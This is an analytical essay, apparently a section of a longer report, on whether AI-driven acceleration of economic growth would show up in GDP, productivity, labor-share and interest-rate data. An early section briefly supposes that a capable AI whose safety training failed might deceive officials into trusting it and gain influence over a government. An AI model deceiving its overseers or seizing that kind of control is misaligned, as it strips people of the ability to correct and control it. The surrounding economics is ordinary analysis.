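By the time 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, AI had improved faster than most participants expected. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, and AI experts 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent.

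This is a reason to trust both groups less about the speed of AI progress, and superforecasters least. It is weaker evidence against their growth forecasts. Superforecasters already thought AGI was likely by 2100, so their 2.75 percent figure came mainly from doubts about its economic effects, which none of the AI tests measured.

Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in neither group did better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities. World growth also usually changes slowly, so the past average is hard to beat as a forecast of next year's figure, but a rule that assumes no change can never predict a break in the trend.

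### Whether the decisive changes would come before growth

Kokotajlo thinks forecasters pay too much attention to gross world product (GWP). He argues that the most important point for AI risk is when people lose most of their ability to influence how AI turns out. That could easily happen years before economic growth speeds up, because the two depend on different abilities and delays.

AI can raise world growth noticeably only if it is cheap enough to replace many workers and firms design products, build factories and compete with established companies. A single very capable system could influence a government even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. If its safety training had failed, it might only need to persuade officials that the training had worked, rather than seize power. Rival governments might also keep their best AI secret, in which case much of it would never reach the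 market.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, but world growth didn't clearly take off until the nineteenth century. Commenters on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another version of the essay, disputed this using growth data from before 1820. In Roodman's series, growth between 1500 and 1700 was about five times its rate in the first millennium, but still only 0.19 percent a year, far too little for anyone at the time to notice. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the leading countries would be a better gauge than world output.

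Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff is the best reply. Before anyone builds an AI that could take control of a government, many companies will probably have built weaker ones that are still extremely useful. The companies will have strong reasons to sell these systems, and AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. Growth could then rise in the months or years before the most dangerous systems exist.

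This reply is convincing for AI that companies sell widely, but less so for AI that is secret or very expensive. It also depends on growth rising enough to notice. A lasting increase of one percentage point would take about nine years to detect in the world figures, even under favorable assumptions, and a four-year doubling can't be confirmed until the four years are over. A jump to 15 percent would be strong evidence of an enormous change, but growth of 3 percent would do little to rule one out.

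Davidson later used a more direct measure. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff from the point at which AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. Its best guess is that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training AI that reaches that point. The share of tasks AI could readily do could give an earlier warning than output, but no statistical agency publishes it, and researchers would have to agree on which tasks to count before firms had tried using AI for them.

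## What AI has added to growth since 2023

AI can raise growth in two ways, which headlines often merge. Company spending on chips and data centers raises demand as soon as builders and factories get the orders. Later, people who use AI may produce more per hour, which would raise what the economy can produce. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva calls the first effect a demand shock and the second a supply shock. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) writes that the demand shock is already lifting growth, especially in the United States and the Asian countries that supply the hardware, while the supply shock is still to come.

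Growth from the first effect is not evidence of the second. A country's output would rise while it built data centers, even if nobody ended up using them.

### How imported chips enter the accounts

National accounts measure GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports because the other items include goods made abroad. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on a data center. It pays American builders and electricians $40 million and buys $60 million of servers from Taiwan.

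| $ million | United States | Taiwan | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Exports | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Imports | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| GDP | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The servers add $60 million to American investment and $60 million to American imports, so they leave American GDP unchanged. They raise Taiwan's GDP, because Taiwan made them. For the world as a whole, exports and imports cancel, and the full $100 million counts as output.

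Real supply chains cross borders more than once. If $20 million of the servers' price went back to an American firm that designed the chips, the United States would have $20 million of exports, so its GDP would rise by $60 million and Taiwan's by $40 million. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that the American accounts may miss some of this income, which would make the boom's contribution to American GDP look too small.

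Growth also depends on the change in spending, not its level. If the company builds an identical data center every year, it adds nothing to growth after the first year. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on data centers and related infrastructure will exceed $10 trillion in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If spending stayed at that share, it would grow only as fast as the economy. In an economy growing 3 percent a year, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, before subtracting imports.

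Much of that spending may only replace old equipment. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes a boom in which each generation of equipment is cheaper and more powerful than the last, but firms gain only if they keep buying the new one. GDP includes replacement spending in full because it doesn't deduct the value of equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete.

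A finished data center also adds to GDP by selling computing. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign firm's purchase counts as an export. An American firm's purchase is usually an input to something else, so it raises GDP only if it helps the firm produce more.

Carpinelli and colleagues think these sales could soon add as much to GDP as the investment has. By their figures, a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so a fully rented rack pays for itself in less than a year. But they assume that demand stays high and that final users buy a large share of the computing, and they know of no data on who the buyers are.

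### Estimates for 2025

In the most widely repeated estimate, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Without it, growth would have been 0.1 percent (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, later attributed the 92 percent to AI investment.

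That reading goes too far because the category includes medical instruments and photocopiers, as the ING economist James Knightley points out, and the calculation doesn't subtract imports. Furman himself called the calculation mechanical in an interview in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*. He added that without the boom, the country would have imported fewer chips and would probably have had lower interest rates, which would have encouraged other building.

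The same contribution is also a larger share of growth when growth is weak. American output shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent. Furman's 92 percent of growth is therefore about 1.5 percentage points. In the third quarter, when output grew at 4.3 percent, 1.5 points would have been about a third of growth.

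Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from technology investment. This cut the first-quarter contribution from more than one percentage point to about 0.3, because computer imports had more than tripled at an annual rate. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. They put the average net contribution at around 20 percent of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15 percent. Consumer spending added far more in the second and third quarters, 1.7 and 2.4 points.

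When the same economists instead added up the output of technology industries, they found that these industries accounted for about 40 percent of growth in the first half of the year. This method counts sales of computing and chip design as well as investment, but it also counts a lot of ordinary IT work.

Other estimates for 2025 are even further apart. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth because the United States imports most of the equipment, Futurism reports. But economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39 percent of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment, according to Gizmodo. Their broad categories, listed in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), include research and development as well as hardware, software and data centers.

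Goldman had earlier argued that official statistics miss most of AI's effect. Its analysts started from company revenues, removed price increases and foreign production, and estimated that AI had added $160 billion to American output since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. They estimated that measured GDP included only $45 billion of this, or 0.1 points a year, as Fortune (2025) reported.

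The estimates that subtract imports are the right ones for American GDP, but the gross figures are more accurate for the world economy, because imported servers count as output in the countries that made them. Neither kind of estimate measures how much the economy would have grown without AI.

### Estimates for 2026

Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, set out a more careful method in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (July 2026). They add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. The trade figures don't separate computers bound for data centers from those bound for households, so they count only a fraction of this trade, equal to capital goods' share of combined trade in capital and consumer goods.

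By this method, AI spending accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of America's 2.1 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Before subtracting 0.45 points for net imports, the contribution was about 1.2 points.

In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley shows that AI's estimated share of growth depends on what is counted. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, all information processing equipment, software and data centers accounted for 50 percent of growth. Computers and software alone accounted for 44 percent, or 36 percent after subtracting net imports of computers and chips. Knightley suspects that even 36 percent is slightly high, because firms also buy computers and software for purposes other than AI, and settles on about a third.

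| Estimate | Period | Share of growth before subtracting imports | Share after subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% | – |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | – | about 20% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% | 36% |

The two estimates for 2026 agree well once both subtract imports, but the net figure can change a lot from quarter to quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to that growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, which makes the net contribution close to zero.

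Timing may be part of the reason. Analysts at the firm Euler say that buyers hurried to import equipment before a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products took effect on December 4, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Chips that arrive early and wait in a warehouse count as inventories, not as investment in computers. James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that inventories rose strongly that quarter. If the increase included imported chips, Chinn's comparison understates the net contribution.

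Euler put the effect of the imports at about −1.5 points, and the newspaper wrongly concluded that AI investment was holding American growth back. In the accounts, an imported server is added as investment or inventories and subtracted as an import, so the two entries cancel. Subtracting the import alone makes the purchase appear to reduce domestic output.

### Spending that AI displaced or encouraged

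None of these figures includes the boom's effects on other spending, some of them negative. By Knightley's figures, business investment outside computers and software fell year on year for six quarters in a row, from late 2024 to early 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in computers rose by 37.4 percent and in software by 9.6 percent.

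In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) argues that data centers are taking workers and materials from other projects, and cites reports of businesses that can't find construction workers. Long-term interest rates also rose by about one percentage point over the previous year, and many economists blame AI borrowing for much of that rise, though Baker is less sure. If a data center takes builders away from a block of flats, it adds less to growth than its cost suggests.

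Rising share prices have the opposite effect, because households spend more as their wealth grows. Household financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in about three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Knightley assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which comes to about $500 billion over the period, or $144 billion a year (0.44 percent of GDP). But this attributes the whole rise in wealth to AI, and an assumption of 1 or 2 cents would be just as defensible. Households still spend little on AI directly. Data from two banks suggest that only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month.

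### World growth and the oil shock

World growth has not surged so far. The IMF's October 2026 outlook put it at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). With the same PPP weights, growth averaged 3.6 percent from 1990 to 2019, and its standard deviation was 1.2 points. All three figures are slightly below that average, and the lowest is less than half a standard deviation from it.

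World growth might have been lower without AI. The war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF estimated that the closure would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adjusted. Producers rerouted oil and pumped more elsewhere, and users drew on stocks. These adjustments, which were unrelated to AI, reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

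AI investment helped offset the remaining loss. In April, the IMF had forecast growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 on the assumption of a short war. The war lasted much longer, but the October forecast was still 3.1 percent, up from 3.0 percent in July. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes the slight improvement largely to spending on AI infrastructure, which led the IMF to raise its forecasts for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

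Soto and colleagues' method gives a gross AI contribution of about 1.2 percentage points to American growth in early 2026. The United States produces 26.5 percent of world output at market exchange rates, so a year at that pace would add roughly 0.3 points to world growth. This estimate includes the servers that other countries made for American data centers, but it omits data centers built elsewhere and does not subtract the spending that AI displaced. The effect is a quarter of the usual year-to-year variation in world growth, so the oil shock alone could hide it.

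The effect is much easier to see in the countries that make the equipment. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were over 80 percent higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, 凤凰网 reports. These figures measure the value of exports, so higher chip prices account for part of the rise. The United States and China generate more than three-quarters of net import demand for AI equipment, according to the Associated Press, so a cut in spending by a few American and Chinese companies would quickly reduce growth in the countries that supply them. The IMF's forecasts assume that the boom will moderate.

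### The IMF's three scenarios

The IMF also modeled three ways in which AI could change its forecast. Deniz Igan of the IMF's research department described them in an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai (葛 2026, *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*).

| Scenario | What happens | World output compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | Faster adoption raises total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.8% over ten years, with two-thirds of the gain in the first five | +0.6% by 2029, nearly +1% in the long run |
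| Capacity bottlenecks | Asian suppliers can't keep up, equipment prices jump and productivity gains arrive late | +0.2% by 2029 |
| Market correction | Productivity gains disappoint and American share prices fall by 20% | −1.1% by 2028 |

Even the best of these would barely show in world growth. If output rose 0.6 percent above the forecast between 2027 and 2029, growth would be about 0.2 points a year higher, and an ordinary test might never confirm even a half-point rise. The correction scenario would be easier to notice, because output would fall 1.8 percent below the forecast in the United States and 1.7 percent below it in the Asian economies at the center of the supply chain.

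Georgieva gives a larger figure for the longer run. She thinks AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, which would leave output about 5 percent higher by the end. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the scenario, which shows only the gain beyond what the IMF's ordinary forecast already includes. Both figures are far smaller than the 15 to 30 percent annual growth in forecasts of transformative AI.

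### American productivity in 2026

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to November 2026 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter alone, but that does not by itself show a productivity boom, because it covers only one quarter and includes the effect of changes in hours worked.

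The two numbers also came from different versions of the data. The November productivity figure used a first estimate of GDP growth, 3.4 percent, which the Commerce Department raised to 4.3 percent later that month. On December 8, BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth over the year to 2.4 percent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Business outside farming | Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | Over the year |
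|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Hours worked | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Output per hour | 4.9% | 2.4% |

The quarterly rate was the highest since 2020, but less than one standard deviation (3.9 points in Kahn and Rich's postwar data) above the average. Firms may also have got more work out of existing staff, as they often do when sales rise. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month during the quarter (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*).

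Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so productivity growth has returned to normal after an unusually slow period.

Even that rise of 0.8 points could be chance. If quarters are independent and as variable as in the earlier postwar decades, the average of the 27 quarters since 2019 has a standard error of about 0.75 points, nearly as large as the rise. The faster period also started three years before the release of ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, which disrupted both output and hours.

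### Whether AI shows in the productivity data

Several economists see an early effect of AI. Goldman Sachs (2025) found that technology and related sectors, such as scientific research and consulting, had contributed much more than other sectors to productivity growth over the previous five years. It considered the technology industry's gains "probably at least partially related to AI". One would expect AI's effects to appear first in these industries, but they also led the productivity revival of the late 1990s, so their lead is weak evidence for a new cause.

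Soto and colleagues looked for a change in productivity growth over time in three groups of American industries, divided by how much of their work AI could affect. The most exposed group included information, finance and professional services, and the least exposed included construction, hotels and transport. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, but the trend in each group stayed much the same after AI tools spread. If AI were already having a large effect, growth in the most exposed industries should have pulled further ahead.

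This is the best evidence so far against a large effect, though it couldn't rule out a small one. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* also concludes that AI isn't yet significantly raising productivity. But it rejects Goldman's claim that AI investment added nothing to GDP, and so attributes AI's effect on growth more to spending than to efficiency.

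Experiments, by contrast, consistently find gains. Soto and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Cui and colleagues on three field experiments with software developers, and an earlier study of generative AI at work. Such experiments usually measure a single task. Suppose AI makes workers 10 percent more productive at a task that takes up a fifth of their time, and a third of all workers use it for that task. National output would then see a one-time rise of about 0.7 percent. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.2 points a year to growth, too little to detect in the national figures.

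Actual use may be lower still, since Soto and colleagues report shallow use in surveys even where many firms say they have adopted AI. Early figures would also be weak under the productivity J-curve, so the lack of a visible effect so far is poor evidence about the next ten years.

The FRED Blog (2026) points out that data centers can raise output per hour by adding to the capital stock. A data center employs few people and earns a lot of rent, so average output per hour rises as more open, even if their customers work no more efficiently than before. Even a clear rise in output per hour therefore might not come from people using AI.

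Economists also can no longer use computer prices to judge how efficiently computers are made, as they did in the 1990s. Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026 because demand had outrun supply. Under the old method, economists would have taken that rise as a sign that the industry was getting worse at making computers.

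Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada argue that AI has had a large effect that conventional statistics barely show. Their paper, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimates that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. Better algorithms contributed the most to that growth, along with more data centers and more efficient hardware.

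An adjustment of that size could greatly increase measured growth. Suppose AI services start at 0.1 percent of spending and everything else stays flat. In one year, spending on AI doubles while its quality-adjusted quantity rises 21-fold, so its quality-adjusted price falls by about 90 percent. Measured with a chain index, the whole economy would grow by 1.1 percent that year.

The result depends on what "quality" means. Korinek and McKelvey's figure measures the AI industry's output, adjusted for capability, while users' productivity depends on how much more work they get done with AI. A lawyer whose AI system becomes twenty times as capable does not finish twenty times as many cases, because courts and clients still take as long as before. The system a law firm buys is also an input to legal services, so improving it should raise GDP only as far as the firm's own output improves.

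## How a future surge could be traced to AI

A technology that greatly raised growth would also change other things, such as workers' share of income and the kinds of equipment firms buy. Some of these changes might appear before growth speeds up. The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests based on such changes in a 2015 paper, which a journal published in 2021. The results below come from a revised version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), which defines the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year.

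### Nordhaus's tests

In Nordhaus's model, an economy produces everything with labor and information capital, such as computers and software. Information capital improves quickly, and people save a fixed share of output to buy more of it. Growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 1.25 percent more information capital per worker when it becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor.

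With an elasticity above 1, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on information capital, because their use of it rises by more than its price falls. Its share of income approaches 100 percent, and output comes almost entirely from an input the economy can keep making more of. If that input improves by 10 percent a year, the part of growth that comes from reinvestment also rises by 10 percent a year, doubling about every seven years. With an elasticity below 1, capital's share shrinks and growth falls toward the growth rate of the labor force. This is the bottleneck problem from the debate over explosive growth, where a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1.

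Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labor force, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improved by 10 percent a year. Growth looked ordinary for decades and became enormous after about 70 years. It passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. By year 80, wages were growing by 200 percent a year, even though workers' share of income was approaching zero.

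Consumers could also raise growth by shifting their spending toward fast-improving products, but only up to the growth rate of the fastest-growing industry. Nordhaus found no sign of such a shift in 89 categories of American spending since 1929. Products whose prices fell tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

He then applied six tests to American data on production.

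| What should happen as the singularity approaches | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labor is above 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | About 2100 |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | – |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive | More than a century away |
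| Total factor productivity (TFP) speeds up outside the computer industry | Negative | – |

The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to measure. Nordhaus cites estimates from 0.7, for American manufacturing, to about 1.25. His own estimate for American business from 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if technology favored neither input and 0.66 if it steadily favored one of them. The true value could therefore be above or below 1.

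Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because most of the tests failed and the two positive trends were very slow. The failed tests are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2014. The projected dates are much weaker evidence, because they assume that past trends continue in a straight line. In his model, if the elasticity is 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income rises with effective capital per worker (quantity adjusted for quality) raised to the power 0.2. If effective capital per worker grows by 15 percent a year, capital's share of income takes 64 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent. If effective capital per worker doubles every year, the same rise takes 13 years. A sudden improvement in AI could therefore bring the date much closer, even if the earlier trend showed no sign of it.

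Newer data leave some of the results unchanged. Since 2019, American output per hour has grown at close to its postwar average, so the productivity test still shows no acceleration beyond past rates. Productivity trends in the industries most exposed to AI haven't changed much either.

The test of information capital's share would probably give a stronger result. Computers' share of the capital stock had been falling when Nordhaus wrote, but investment in them was growing rapidly in 2026. Computer prices were also rising, which complicates his method of estimating how easily information capital replaces other capital. He based his estimates on how much information capital's share of the capital stock rose as its price fell. When price and share rise together, the same calculation gives an elasticity of substitution below 1, even if they are rising because demand has grown faster than supply.

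### Labor's share of income

Of these tests, capital's share of income has changed the most. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income, the total income earned in production. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), that put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

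The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a narrower measure, pay as a share of output in businesses outside farming. It was 52.9 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, GDN Online reports. In the same quarter, pay was 50.4 percent of gross domestic income, according to the Tax Foundation. Comparing an old figure from one measure with a new figure from the other would show a fall that hadn't happened.

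Nordhaus counted all income other than pay as capital's share. By the BLS measure, that share was about 37 percent in the late twentieth century and 47 percent in mid-2026. If it kept rising at its average pace since 2000, it would reach 80 percent in about 85 years. But labor's share fell by 1.6 percent, or nearly 0.9 percentage points, in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). At that pace, capital's share would reach 80 percent in the 2060s. One year is a poor basis for a projection, especially a year with an oil shock, because labor's share falls whenever prices rise faster than pay.

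AI can't explain most of the fall in labor's share since 2000, because roughly three-quarters of it, by the BLS measure, came before the pandemic and so before ChatGPT. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compares the recent fall with those after earlier recessions. Labor's share usually rises in a recession, falls during the recovery and rises again late in the expansion. Since 2020 it has followed the first two parts of that pattern. The recent fall also happened within industries, rather than because output moved to industries where labor's share is lower, and the same was true after the previous two recessions.

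Economists have proposed several other causes:

- Large firms with few workers have taken over more of their markets, and some firms have raised prices further above costs.
- Unions have weakened, and companies have moved well-paid work abroad.
- Tax changes encouraged business owners to report their pay as profit. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate sector to this, according to econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*
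- Housing has become more expensive. National accounts include the rent that homeowners would otherwise pay, and ITIF reports that rental income rose by 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68 percent for wages and salaries.

The housing explanation applies to the whole-economy measure but not to the BLS one, so it is worth looking at both. If AI were the cause, labor's share should fall fastest in the industries that had handed the most work to AI, and it should keep falling late in an expansion, when it has often recovered. But a steady labor share wouldn't rule AI out, because in Nordhaus's model, better information capital raises both output and labor's share if the elasticity is below 1.

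### Where the growth appears

If AI caused a surge, growth should rise most in the industries and countries that use it most. The test has to compare changes in growth rates, because heavy users of AI may have been growing faster already. Suppose that when a surge begins, annual growth in output per hour rises from 2 to 6 percent among heavy users and from 1 to 4 percent among light users. That is a rise of four percentage points for heavy users and three for light ones, so only one point is associated with using AI more.

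Faster growth among heavy AI users could still have another cause. These users include finance and information companies, whose measured output would also rise in a financial boom. The comparison can also understate AI's effect, because it misses any benefit that reaches every industry equally. It is more convincing if growth rises with each increase in AI use, and if each industry speeds up only after it adopts AI.

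Comparing countries raises a similar problem, because the countries that use AI most tend to be rich. During a recovery from a war, they might grow faster because the fighting was elsewhere or because their governments could borrow more. Dumke's study of the postwar boom suggests that a researcher could test whether each country's lost output, earlier growth rate and use of AI still helped explain its growth when the other two were held constant.

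Analysts also have to distinguish countries that use AI from countries that make the equipment for it. South Korea could grow quickly by selling chips without its own firms becoming more efficient. If orders for data centers fell, its growth would drop, but productivity gains in countries that use AI should mostly remain.

A large surge would be easy to see in national accounts. For the United States alone to raise world growth from 3 to 7 percent at market exchange rates, its growth would have to rise by about 15 percentage points. If no group of countries or industries showed a large acceleration, the world figure would need checking.

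### Hours worked and the old trend

AI that does part of people's work should raise output faster than hours worked, but so should many economic recoveries, at least at first. Fortune (2026) reports that American output grew by 1.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while hours worked grew by only 0.3 percent. But Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the fall in labor's share largely predate the AI boom.

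How long the gap between output and hours lasts would help to distinguish AI from a recovery. In a recovery, the gap should close once firms have as much work as their staff can handle, because they must then hire to grow further. If output kept growing quickly for several years with little hiring, a recovery would become a poor explanation. The cause could still be something other than AI, such as new oil fields, which employ few people for what they produce.

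Growth that continues after output passes its old trend is better evidence against recovery. Catch-up is then the main alternative to AI as an explanation. German output per person kept growing by 3.5 percent a year for twelve years after it passed the pre-1914 trend, partly because firms were still adopting American methods. Catch-up should be strongest in poorer countries, while AI should also raise growth in countries that already use the best methods. If the United States stayed near 2 percent while India and Indonesia grew by 10 percent, catch-up would be the more natural explanation, even if Indian firms used a lot of AI to catch up.

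### What interest rates can show

Real interest rates, meaning rates after expected inflation, could give evidence before a surge begins. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. They would rather spend now, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

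*r* = *δ* + *g*/*θ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *δ* is impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person, and *θ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With *δ* at 1 percent and *θ* equal to 1, the real rate is 2 percent when growth is 1 percent and 31 percent when growth is 30 percent. Economists use values of *θ* from about 0.2 to 2. Even with *θ* at 2, growth of 30 percent would imply a real rate of 16 percent.

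A ten-year rate depends on average growth over the ten years. If investors expected nine years of 1 percent growth and then one year of 30 percent, the rule would give a ten-year rate of about 4.9 percent. That is far below the 31 percent it would give for 30 percent growth every year, but more than double the 2 percent it would give for steady 1 percent growth.

Chow and colleagues tested the link with inflation-protected government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth. But the bonds have existed for only a few decades, and ten-year periods that begin in neighboring years mostly overlap, so the evidence is much weaker than the number of data points suggests.

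High rates wouldn't necessarily mean that investors expected AI to make them rich. Fear that AI would kill everyone would also discourage saving and so raise rates. Nor would low rates prove that investors expected little from AI. Chow and colleagues give several exceptions to their rule:

- If AI makes future incomes more uncertain, people may save more in case things go badly.
- If people care only about how their spending compares with others', growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less.
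- New goods could keep extra money just as useful to people however rich they become.

The income from AI could also go mainly to shareholders. In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Nordhaus also expected real rates to fall toward zero as growth accelerated.

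So far, news about AI has tended to lower interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American government bonds around 30 dates on which leading companies released major AI models. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this means investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi note that the falls are also consistent with higher expected growth if the gains go mostly to wealthy savers, or if AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

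Many estimates of the U.S. natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in this rate over three-day windows around different kinds of news. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI releases. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise and central bank news for none of it, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

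Interest rates can help show whether investors react to AI, but their level is weak evidence about growth as long as economists disagree about which way AI should move them. The one-point rise alone is therefore not a reliable forecast of faster growth from AI. Rates also aren't independent of labor's share. Liberty Street Economics' *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026) finds that structural changes that move the natural rate of interest also affect labor's share, so treating the two as separate evidence for AI could count the same change twice.

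### What output figures can miss

National accounts value most products at the price people pay, so a free AI service adds little or nothing to measured household consumption. It can reduce GDP. If someone replaces an adviser who charges $200 a year with a free chatbot that gives equally good advice, measured consumption falls by $200 until they spend the money on something else.

Unmeasured benefits from AI would have to be very large to hide a surge in growth. Suppose a billion people each get $100 a year of unmeasured benefit from free AI. That is $100 billion, or 0.1 percent of a $100 trillion world economy. Counting it would raise growth by 0.1 percentage points in the year it appeared, and by nothing after that unless the benefit kept growing. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, the unmeasured benefit would have to rise by about $1 trillion a year.

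Nordhaus made a similar calculation for information technology. American households' purchases of it came to about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2002. If statisticians had understated its growth by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper bound, total growth would have been 0.25 points too low. (He gives 0.025, apparently a slip.)

Businesses bought the other 77 percent of information technology, and statisticians are less likely to miss the benefits there. If an airline uses AI to fill more seats, its output rises even if statisticians don't know how good the AI is, and they would record the gain as growth in the airline's TFP. This is why Nordhaus ran his test outside the computer industry. The same reasoning can be used to check claims that AI output is growing by thousands of percent a year. If those improvements are making business users much more productive, TFP should grow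 faster in industries whose output is easy to measure, such as airlines or steel.

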